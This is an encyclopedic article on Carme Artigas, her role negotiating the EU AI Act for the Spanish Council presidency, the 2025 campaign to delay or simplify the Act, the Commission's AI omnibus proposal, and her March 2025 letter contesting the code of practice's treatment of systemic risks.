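# Carme Artigas's 2025 opposition to weakening or delaying the EU AI Act

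## Carme Artigas and the law she helped negotiate

Carme Artigas is a Spanish technology entrepreneur who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence from 2020 to 2023. In that post she led the member states' side in the final negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). When companies and governments pressed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to delay or loosen the law in 2025, she publicly opposed weakening it, notably in a letter she co-signed that March.

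### Career

Artigas trained as a chemical engineer and has worked mostly in business. Between 1999 and 2003 she ran Ericsson Innova, an investment fund of the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson, and had management duties at nine unlisted technology companies, according to Nazca (2026), the Spanish private equity firm where she now works. In 2006 she co-founded Synergic Partners, a big data company, which analysed very large datasets. The telephone group Telefónica bought it at the end of 2015, and she stayed as chief executive until the end of 2018, when Telefónica had fully absorbed it. Those dates come from Fundación Euroamérica's *Carme Artigas* (2021), a CV from her years in government.

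Artigas became secretary of state in January 2020, the first person to hold the post. She left on 27 December 2023, the date of the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1223/2023* (2023), less than three weeks after negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

Artigas took on two international roles while she was still in office. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced a 38-member advisory body on AI with Artigas and Google's James Manyika as co-chairs, as Nover reported in *The UN takes on AI*. South Summit's speaker biography, *Carme Artigas*, gives both 2024 and 2025 as the year that role ended. She has been a senior fellow at the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre on science and international affairs, since October 2023.

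Nazca announced on 7 September 2026, about eighteen months after the March 2025 letter, that Artigas was joining as an operating partner. She chairs its new technology committee and works on investments in early-stage companies and in dual-use technologies, which have both civil and military applications. At the time of the letter she was out of government, and she had been a founder and fund manager in the industry that the Act's critics said it would burden.

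### What the Council presidency does

The Commission proposes EU laws, but they are adopted by two co-legislators, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states. Each first settles its own position on a proposal. The two then try to agree on one text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which the Commission also takes part. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to the European Sources Online chronology.

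Parliament sends the members in charge of the file to negotiate, in this case the Italian Brando Benifei and the Romanian Dragoș Tudorache. The member state holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, negotiates for the Council. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023, so Artigas, a Spanish secretary of state, negotiated for all 27 governments.

Those governments' ambassadors in Brussels approve the presidency's negotiating mandate beforehand and must endorse the resulting text. Artigas therefore had to bargain with Parliament and her own side at the same time, and her own side nearly caused the talks to fail over general-purpose AI models.

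### The dispute over general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. In 2023 most people in the debate called these models foundation models. The Commission's original proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI. The Council of the EU's press release on the final deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), lists rules for high-impact general-purpose models among the main additions to that proposal.

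The Spanish presidency wanted a graduated approach, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. At a technical meeting on 10 November 2023, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the planned rules on models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* links the episode to fears among European start-ups, such as France's Mistral, that the law would stifle them.

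The three governments' alternative became public nine days later. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) described a joint paper in which they backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. They would face no sanctions at first, though a sanctions system could follow if they broke the code. The governments argued that the risks lie in how AI is applied, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, added that Europe needed this approach to compete at the top level in AI.

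The case for regulating the models themselves is based on how companies use them. One model can underlie thousands of products, and a firm that builds a recruitment tool on it usually cannot examine or repair the model. A rule that binds only the application therefore falls on the party least able to meet it. The Council makes a similar point in its press release, describing high-impact models as ones that "can disseminate systemic risks along the value chain".

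Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported. On 1 December the ambassadors approved a revised mandate for the presidency. On 5 December Artigas told a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers that she had a "sufficiently concrete but also broad mandate", according to Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023).

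The last trilogue opened at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December, and its first session ran for 22 hours. In that session the negotiators provisionally agreed on the rules for models. The text included the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but in addition to binding rules rather than in place of them. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the result as close to the Commission's draft compromise between the Spanish plan and the wishes of the three governments. A second long session, mostly on police use of AI and on prohibited practices, ended shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks in total. Artigas called the agreement "a historical achievement, and a huge milestone towards the future".

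Agence Europe judged that in the final deal Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on models, while the Council had the upper hand on security. For example, the Council won exceptions to the ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places. The outcome on models was also much closer to the graduated plan of Artigas's presidency than to what three of the Council's largest members had asked for. It is harder to establish how much of that was her personal doing, since press reports attribute the plan to "the Spanish Presidency" and quote her mainly as its public voice.

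Artigas led the negotiations for the Council and secured a provisional political agreement, appearing at the closing press conference beside Benifei, Tudorache and the commissioner Thierry Breton. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, both after she had left office, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Her later biographies give her more credit than this. Santander's *Carme Artigas* describes her as the "lead negotiator" who secured the Act's approval.

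### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and bans those in the highest category. The original text banned eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases.

High-risk AI systems are the category below the banned ones. Companies may sell them if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality and technical documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on credit. Some high-risk systems stand alone, like a CV sorter, while others are part of a product already covered by EU safety law, like the AI in a surgical robot. The original timetable gave the second kind an extra year.

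The requirements for high-risk systems are broad, and harmonised standards are supposed to set out what meeting them involves in practice. These standards are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A company can comply without them, but it then has to work out for itself what is enough and be ready to defend its answer. The delay in producing the standards became a large part of the argument for delaying the law.

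General-purpose models have a chapter of their own, with two levels of duty. Every provider of such a model has to draw up technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk have to do considerably more:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
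- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- protect the model against cyberattack

The European Commission explains systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. This cannot be measured directly in a model, so the Act uses a proxy, presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The figure is a total for the whole of training. Agence Europe mistakenly treated it as a computing speed in its report on the deal. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

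*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic on its own initiative.

For models, a code of practice initially did the job that standards do elsewhere. Providers can use this voluntary document to show that they meet their duties, which apply whether or not they sign it. The code descends from those that the three governments had wanted in place of law. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says that providers of models with systemic risk may rely on codes of practice until harmonised standards exist. A phrase like "assess and mitigate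 systemic risks" can be read in many ways, so whoever influences the code's wording has considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

Fines are graded the same way. The December 2023 deal capped them at the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and the higher of €15 million and 3% for most other breaches, with lower caps for small companies.

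### The original timetable

The negotiators' December 2023 agreement already included staggered start dates. The Act would generally apply two years after it entered into force, but the bans and the rules on models would apply sooner. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the final provision, which set four dates.

| Date | What was due to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on prohibited practices, and general provisions such as the duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with |
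| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; the Act's governance bodies; rules for the organisations that certify high-risk systems; most of the provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, the duties to tell people about certain uses of AI, and fines on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | The requirements for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under existing EU safety law |

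An amending law of July 2026 moved the high-risk dates, but those for general-purpose models stood.

The duties for these models applied from 2 August 2025. Article 113 delayed Article 101, which covers fines on model providers, until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's wider enforcement powers also began. For a year, a company launching a new model in the EU had legal obligations that the Commission could not yet enforce. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness notes.

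The European Commission says that in the intervening year its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and that most of the relevant providers signed the code of practice. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to compel providers to hand over documents and give it access to a model for evaluation. It can also now order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

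When Artigas signed the letter in March 2025, only the AI Act's bans and general provisions applied. The code of practice was still a draft, the duties on models would not take effect for another five months, and no company had yet had to meet any of the requirements for high-risk systems.

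## The case for delaying and simplifying the Act

Under the AI Act's timetable, companies were supposed to have the tools to comply before the rules applied to them. By mid-2025, the code of practice for general-purpose models was late, and the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were even further behind. Nearly everyone who wanted a delay based their argument on these problems, but they disagreed about which rules to postpone.

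Supporters of a delay usually proposed to "stop the clock" by passing a short amending law that postpones the dates when parts of an existing law begin to apply. The EU had recently done this with its sustainability rules for companies.

### The chief executives' letter

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and three other commissioners. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter. Its signatories included the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Mistral, which develops general-purpose AI models.

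The executives argued that AI would reshape whole industries and that Europe could benefit because of its strong industrial base. They said "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were putting this opportunity at risk, both for European AI developers and for other companies trying to deploy AI at scale. They asked for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

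The executives wanted the two-year pause to let companies prepare and to allow "further simplification of the new rules". The second purpose goes well beyond a request for time, because the law might have changed by the end of the pause. They accepted that AI should be regulated, provided the regulation was simple and practical. In the letter, they did not estimate the cost of compliance or specify which provisions should change, though they said they had detailed proposals ready.

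The request to delay the duties for AI models also came very late, since those duties were due to apply within a month and only Parliament and the Council could change the date.

### The small-business argument

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital companies, asked for much less. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, its secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), supported the Act's aims but objected to enforcing it before the technical standards were ready. By October 2025, the European standards bodies had published 15 of the 45 standards needed. The Commission had not yet published any of them, which it must do before a standard carries the presumption of compliance. Even on optimistic projections, nearly half of the 45 would not be ready by August 2026.

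The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test an AI system under a regulator's supervision, and it gives small companies priority access to them. In May 2025 only Spain had a sandbox ready, and it was not yet fully tested. Ten member states had not proposed the legislation to create one. An EU project to help governments set them up was due to deliver its final guidance in July 2026, a month before the deadline. Only eight member states had clearly named the authorities that would supervise the market, so in most countries a small company did not know which authority to ask.

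Toffaletti argued that small companies therefore had to either guess how to comply and risk expensive rework, or hold back products, while large model developers could absorb the cost with their compliance teams. He wanted the high-risk rules enforced against small companies no earlier than six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were all in place.

This is the best-documented version of the case for delay because it ties the length of the pause to things anyone can check. But standards are optional, so companies could still comply without them, though at greater expense and with less certainty. And with no final date, one late standard could delay the rules for small companies indefinitely.

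### What the governments wanted

Poland held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025 and brought the idea of stopping the clock to a meeting of ministers on 6 June. Its background note, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), lists the idea among many gathered from stakeholders, including industry associations. The idea was to move dates "if compliance tools like standards are not available".

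Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, explained the position a few days later to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. Standerski opposed an unconditional pause, but was willing for a pause to cover the rules for models if the code of practice was not ready. He suggested that the Commission could informally agree not to take governments to court over those rules in the meantime. Bertuzzi understood that the Commission's discussions had so far covered only the high-risk rules.

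Industry helps write the standards, so if the law waits for them, companies that dislike the law have a reason to work slowly. This problem with conditional delay came up in the same interview, where Standerski acknowledged that some people feared enforcement with a conditional date "will never happen".

Other governments took different positions in June. Czechia wanted two more years for every part of the Act not yet in force, including the duties on models, according to Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, was "very open" to reviewing longer deadlines because the standards were missing, Table.Media reported. Spain, whose government Artigas had left eighteen months earlier, was less enthusiastic. Its digital minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but not deregulation, and told the meeting, "It's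 not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

By the autumn the code of practice was out and the argument centred on high-risk systems. Denmark now held the Council presidency, and its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause in an interview on 10 October, reported by Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Olsen said companies lacked the right standards and guidelines, and asked, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" She blamed public authorities rather than business. Stieffatre named Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as other supporters of pausing parts of the Act.

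On 18 November, the day before the Commission presented its proposal, France and Germany backed a one-year delay of the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). The two governments had argued in 2023 that the law should regulate applications rather than models, but they were now asking for more time on the rules for applications.

### Draghi's call

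Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness in 2024. He became the best-known supporter of the campaign for delay with a speech on 16 September 2025. The speech's published text, Draghi (2025) in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, is more limited than the call to pause the whole Act that some coverage described.

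Draghi called the Act a source of uncertainty but said that its first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". He thought the codes of practice and the Commission's August guidelines had clarified responsibilities. He objected to the next stage, the high-risk rules in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, and said that "implementation of this stage should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He set no end date and did not mention missing standards. He was worried about the rules' effects, and finishing the standards would not necessarily resolve that concern.

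Draghi also wanted enforcement to be based on after-the-fact assessment of models' real capabilities and demonstrated risks. That would be a bigger change than a pause, because the high-risk rules require a company to show that its system complies before selling it. As evidence that Europe was falling behind, he said that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, China 15 and the EU three. The high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone, so they cannot have caused that gap directly, though the prospect of them may have deterred companies.

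The European demands compare as follows.

| Who and when (2025) | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, June | Delay if standards are missing | Delay if the code is missing |
| Czechia, June | Two years | Two years |
| Chief executives, July | Two years | Two years |
| Draghi, September | Pause with no set end | No pause |
| DIGITAL SME Alliance, October | For small companies, until six months after the tools are ready | No request |
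| Denmark, October | Pause while standards are missing | No request |
| France and Germany, November | One year | No request |

### Pressure from the United States

The US government had objected earlier, mainly over the rules for models. In the spring of 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments opposing the draft code of practice. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, relied on unnamed people for the letter's contents, but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had arrived. In a detailed commentary seen by Bertuzzi (2025), described in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the US government asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation or at least fix the code. It wanted the code to be more flexible and less prescriptive, with stronger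 protection for trade secrets.

American companies had similar complaints. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft code "unworkable and infeasible" in February and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. Kroet and Genovese report in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that Google was among several companies that asked for a grace period on the code. The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, told the Commission in June that the August deadline left too little time.

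The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed the Polish idea on the day of the June meeting. Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) argued that the heaviest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models, most of them American, and that European businesses depend on those models. They put the initial compliance cost for a small firm building high-risk systems at €300,000 to €400,000, attributing the figure to the EU's impact assessment. They also compared the 98% of American small businesses that use an AI-enabled tool with the 13.5% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2024. That comparison is shaky because "AI-enabled tool" is a very loose category, and the Chamber's own figure for American small businesses using generative AI is 40%.

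In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose laws target American technology companies, aiming at digital regulation in general. In November, an unnamed senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the AI Act and other digital laws (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*).

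The pressure is well documented. Whether it caused the Commission's proposal can only be inferred, and the evidence is mixed. The timing and the official's account fit that explanation. But the missing standards and the requests from member states could explain a delay to the high-risk rules on their own, and the Commission did not postpone the duties on models, where American objections were strongest.

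### How the Commission changed its position

At the June meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU should "not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were late. She also warned that talk of delay was creating uncertainty and making companies less willing to engage.

A month later, with the deadline for models approaching, the Commission sounded much firmer. On 4 July Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", IAPP reported. He pointed to the legal deadlines already in the Act. Even then, another spokesperson said that all options remained open for the simplification package planned for the end of the year.

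The Commission then softened its wording. Kroet reports in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* that Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament on 22 September that there would be no "overall moratorium". That left room for a partial one. By 7 November Regnier was describing an ongoing "reflection" on delaying "targeted parts" of the Act, and on 19 November the Commission proposed such a delay. It had kept to its July position on the August 2025 deadline for models but abandoned it for the high-risk rules.

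### The AI omnibus as proposed

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (the AI omnibus) in 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argued that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities would raise the cost of the rules for high-risk AI systems so much that the original start date was no longer justified.

Its solution was to delay the rules until the Commission had issued a decision confirming that adequate support for compliance existed. The rules for stand-alone systems would apply six months after that decision, and the rules for AI in regulated products twelve months after it.

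If no decision came in time, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The longest possible delays were therefore 16 and 12 months. These final dates limited what anyone could gain by working slowly on the standards, the problem raised in the Polish interview. The Commission could start the countdown before all the standards were finished, because the support could also consist of common specifications or its own guidelines. But companies might get only six months' notice of the actual start date.

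A later start would also exempt some systems indefinitely, because the Act applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The Commission proposed to clarify that selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launched a hiring tool in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but if the rules started in December 2027, it could keep selling the same tool without complying. Systems intended for public authorities would still have to comply by August 2030.

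Several other changes were permanent:

- Companies would lose their general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The Commission and member states would encourage such training instead.
- Providers that judged a system in a high-risk area not to be high-risk would no longer have to register it in the EU database, though they would still have to document their reasoning.
- Somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, would get some of the concessions that the Act gives small ones, such as simpler technical documentation.
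- Companies could use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in any AI system, subject to safeguards.

In what it called initial estimates, the European Commission put the savings from the AI omnibus at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It expected the whole digital package to save up to €5 billion by 2029, more than ten times as much. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description is hard to reconcile with a proposal that removes a general duty on companies and delays the Act's largest set of requirements by up to 16 months.

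The proposal changed little for general-purpose models, leaving the duties and the start date for fines in place. The Commission proposed to give up its power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so the code would stay voluntary. It also wanted its AI Office to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, which would put more of the largest developers' products under a single regulator. Providers of generative AI systems on the market before August 2026 would get six extra months, until 2 February 2027, to mark their systems' output as artificial in a form that machines can detect.

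## Artigas's case against weakening or delaying the Act

Artigas's best-documented intervention of 2025 was a letter about the code of practice for general-purpose models. She and seven current or former members of the European Parliament sent it to Henna Virkkunen on 25 March. The letter did not discuss dates, and the chief executives' request for a two-year pause came three months later. The signatories objected that the code's third draft, which the Commission's AI Office had published earlier in March, let developers of the most powerful models decide for themselves whether to examine many of the risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

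### The March 2025 letter

The eight signatories wrote as negotiators of the law, Artigas for the Spanish presidency of the Council and Benifei as one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. The other lead negotiator, Tudorache, did not sign. The other six signatories had been shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political group. The seven parliamentarians came from four groups, from the centre-right to the Greens. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reported the letter on the day it went out, and Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, published the full text a day later.

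The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is in Article 55 of the Act, which does not list the risks, so the code's drafters had to. Meyer compared their three attempts:

- The first draft treated large-scale disinformation and large-scale discrimination as systemic risks.
- The second no longer mentioned disinformation by name, but kept discrimination and added large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values.
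- The third moved discrimination and risks to democratic processes to a separate list "for potential consideration". According to the official summary of changes, these were risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

The third draft kept four kinds of risk on its compulsory list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Harmful manipulation can include election interference, so the list still covered some of the risk to democracy, but it no longer covered discrimination.

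The signatories began with the Act's purpose, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy. They then cited its definition of systemic risk, which mentions "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". They called the trilogue agreement "crystal clear" on this point and wrote that making such risks optional "was never the intention".

The signatories' main legal point was that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the provider of a covered model must assess. They argued that a model's capabilities, or its size and reach, matter only for deciding whether the rules cover it, and that the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk the model may pose, with no further test of severity. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the largest platforms must assess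 a fixed set of risks once the Commission has designated them.

The signatories called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. They warned that a leading provider might adopt extreme political positions, help foreign interference or restrict the freedom of information while more and more people and businesses came to depend on its model. They thought the change undemocratic because a code would narrow a text that elected legislators had agreed on. They did not explain the legal uncertainty, but a company could follow the code in full and still be in breach of the law if a court read the Act as they did.

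To support the charge of overreach, they cited *Parliament v Council* (case C-355/10), a 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court annulled Council rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature, which must settle the essential rules on a subject in the law itself and may not delegate them. The Court found that some of the annulled rules had binding effects even though they were titled "guidelines".

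The letter ended by asking Virkkunen to ensure a "clear, concrete and strong" code and, if necessary, to reject one that fell short. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission was reserving its position until the final draft. On the day of the letter, Virkkunen said at a Financial Times event that the code should "help industries, stakeholders and SMEs", according to Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*. Benifei was more hopeful after he and other former negotiators met the AI Office that day, and said there was "space for improvement".

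### How well the Act supports the letter

The signatories quoted only the second half of the definition. Article 3(65) begins by defining systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

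The definition of systemic risk refers to capability, as does the test for which models the rules cover, and this is a problem for the letter's main legal point. Small and old models also discriminate, and one can reasonably argue that a harm common to all language models is not "specific to" the capabilities of the best ones. On that reading, systemic risk includes help with designing a pathogen but usually not a biased ranking of job applicants.

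But the narrow reading has difficulties. The Act's preamble includes "harmful bias and discrimination" and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among its examples of systemic risk. A preamble does not create duties, but courts use it to interpret the articles. The preamble also allows a model to count as systemic because of its reach. If only risks tied to frontier capabilities counted, the provider of such a model might have nothing to assess. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, which fits a harm that grows as more products are built on the model.

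*Civil society’s urgent warning*, a 2025 letter to Virkkunen from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights organisation 5Rights, answered three defences of the third draft. One was the capability argument. The groups' reply to it relied mostly on the negotiators' letter, so it adds little independent support. Another defence was that risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, so the companies making those products should deal with them. The groups replied that how a developer trains and fine-tunes a model also affects these risks, and that the Act gives model providers their own duties regardless of what it requires of others.

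The remaining defence was practical, since the experts chairing the drafting wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups objected that only one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited aimed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. It seems right that a code modelled on those frameworks would tend to repeat their omissions, but this shows only that industry practice is a poor guide to the law, not what the law requires.

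The constitutional argument is weaker than the textual one. Article 56 of the Act says that codes should cover "the type and nature of the systemic risks", so the legislature did delegate this task to the drafters, at least in part. Under the same article, they must take the severity and probability of risks into account when setting out how providers should manage them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that severity needs no further attention. The code does not replace Article 55, so a court could find that the article requires more than the code does. The practical worry is that the AI Office would be unlikely to ask for more than its own code.

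Two weeks after the letter, the legal scholar Martin Ebers applied much the same principle but made the opposite complaint, arguing in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft demanded too much. The draft required providers to have outside evaluators assess systemic-risk models before launch, whereas the Act requires adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. Ebers also found no basis in the Act for the draft's request that developers make reasonable efforts to check whether data gathered by others came from a crawler that respected websites' instructions not to copy their content.

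Ebers based the objection on the Commission's power to approve a code formally through an implementing act, which may neither amend nor supplement the law it implements. If so, the code could not drop duties that the Act imposes, as the signatories feared, or add new ones. The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different parts of the same draft. Ebers also complained that about 1,000 stakeholders had taken part under ten coordinating experts, without input from Parliament or oversight by member states. This complaint gives some support to the word "undemocratic", even though Ebers wanted the code to require less.

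The signatories' own authority is harder to weigh. They took part in the negotiations, and outsiders have few ways to check what the negotiators meant. But Artigas had been out of office for fifteen months and could no longer speak for the Council. Courts interpret a law by its text, context and purpose, and give little weight to what its negotiators say afterwards. Taken as a whole, the Act's wording supports the signatories' claim that the code could not treat discrimination and similar harms as optional in every case, but not their claim that the Act is "crystal clear", or that every such harm is a systemic risk once a model is covered.

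### A biased model under three sets of rules

For example, suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, and does not contest the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. Dozens of software firms build recruitment tools on it. The model rates applicants with foreign-sounding names lower than others with the same qualifications, so every one of those tools has the same fault.

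On the letter's reading, the provider must test the model for bias, because discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, the model is covered, and no further condition has to be met. The provider must also judge how serious the bias could become across all the products that use the model and take steps to reduce it, and it cannot leave all of this work to the recruitment firms.

Under the third draft, the provider would have had to examine the four compulsory risks, but could have read the entry on discrimination and chosen not to assess that risk. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, outside evaluators would then have examined only the risks that the provider had selected, and the provider could have argued that it owed the recruitment firms no information about the rest. The high-risk rules, which give such firms duties of their own, did not yet apply. Existing equality law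 would still have protected the rejected applicants if they learned why the tool had ranked them low.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, falls between the two. Its safety and security chapter still requires every signatory to assess the same four risks. But it also requires signatories to follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types they must consider. Non-discrimination is among the examples, so the provider in this case has to consider the bias.

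The provider does not necessarily have to go further. Under the final code, a risk counts as systemic only if it meets the conditions in Article 3(65), including the link to high-impact capabilities. If the provider concludes that its model's bias is no different in kind from that of weaker models, it can leave the bias out of the full assessment. If it concludes that the bias is systemic, it must analyse the risk, decide what level is acceptable and bring the risk within that level before release. The provider makes this judgement first, though the AI Office can challenge it.

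For the signatories, this was a substantial improvement on the third draft but well short of what they had asked for. Their letter may have contributed to the improvement. Meyer reported that Marietje Schaake, one of the experts drafting the code and a former member of the European Parliament, responded warmly to the letter's points about the law's scope. But the civil society groups were pressing for the same change, so the letter's effect is hard to separate from theirs. The final code also kept outside evaluation, with exceptions, despite Ebers's objection.

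### What Artigas has said herself

The wording of the March letter belongs to all eight signatories. Artigas's own remarks on European regulation are fewer and more general. In September 2024, at a technology industry conference in Santander, she defended the Act as a source of trust for consumers and citizens. Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten* (2024) quoted her as saying that the Act would define a framework so that people could adopt AI "con tranquilidad" (with peace of mind).

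This economic argument for the law also answers a complaint that companies would make the following year. If buyers trust AI because the law sets limits on it, regulation can speed up adoption. The missing standards weaken the argument, because a framework gives companies certainty only when they know what it requires. Artigas also said that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, had followed Europe's path. This was an exaggeration, because China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the AI Act was agreed, and the United States had no comparable federal law.

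Artigas's documented opposition in 2025 was to weakening the duties on general-purpose models. No dated statement by her from that year has surfaced on "stop the clock", the AI omnibus, or concessions such as help for small firms or later deadlines. The March letter is compatible with a later start for the high-risk rules.

Her 2026 remarks are more about power than timetables. In June, at the Digital Enterprise Show in Málaga, she said that "power has shifted toward data and technological infrastructure" and called for more transparency and international cooperation, according to the organiser, DES (2026). In an interview that Agenda Pública published on 17 October 2026, she argued that Europe can set its own rules for large technology companies even though it relies on their models and infrastructure. She compared them to energy companies: "Dependemos de las energéticas y también las regulamos"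 ("We depend on the energy companies and we regulate them too").

With this comparison, Artigas was responding to the fear, heightened by American pressure, that Europe depends too much on its suppliers to risk provoking them. The comparison supports Europe's right to regulate better than its ability to enforce its rules. An energy company with power stations and cables in Europe cannot easily leave, but a model developer can withhold a product from the European market or launch it there later. Artigas's other proposal in the interview, that the EU decide which parts of the AI value chain it means to control, is relevant to this weakness. She wanted the EU to pay particular attention to energy and industrial data.

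## Where the two sides disagree and what happened next

Most people who asked for a delay in 2025 wanted it for high-risk systems, while Artigas's March letter was about general-purpose models. The public case against delay therefore came from others, notably a coalition of civil society groups. Artigas and the Act's critics disagreed more directly about whether the Act was a good law.

### Whether companies could comply on time

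On 18 June 2025, twelve days after EU ministers discussed delaying the Act, the head of Spain's AI supervision agency, Ignasi Belda, said the agency would be ready to enforce it on schedule. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Spain will be ready to enforce EU AI Act without delays*, reported the comment amid growing calls from other countries to postpone parts of the law.

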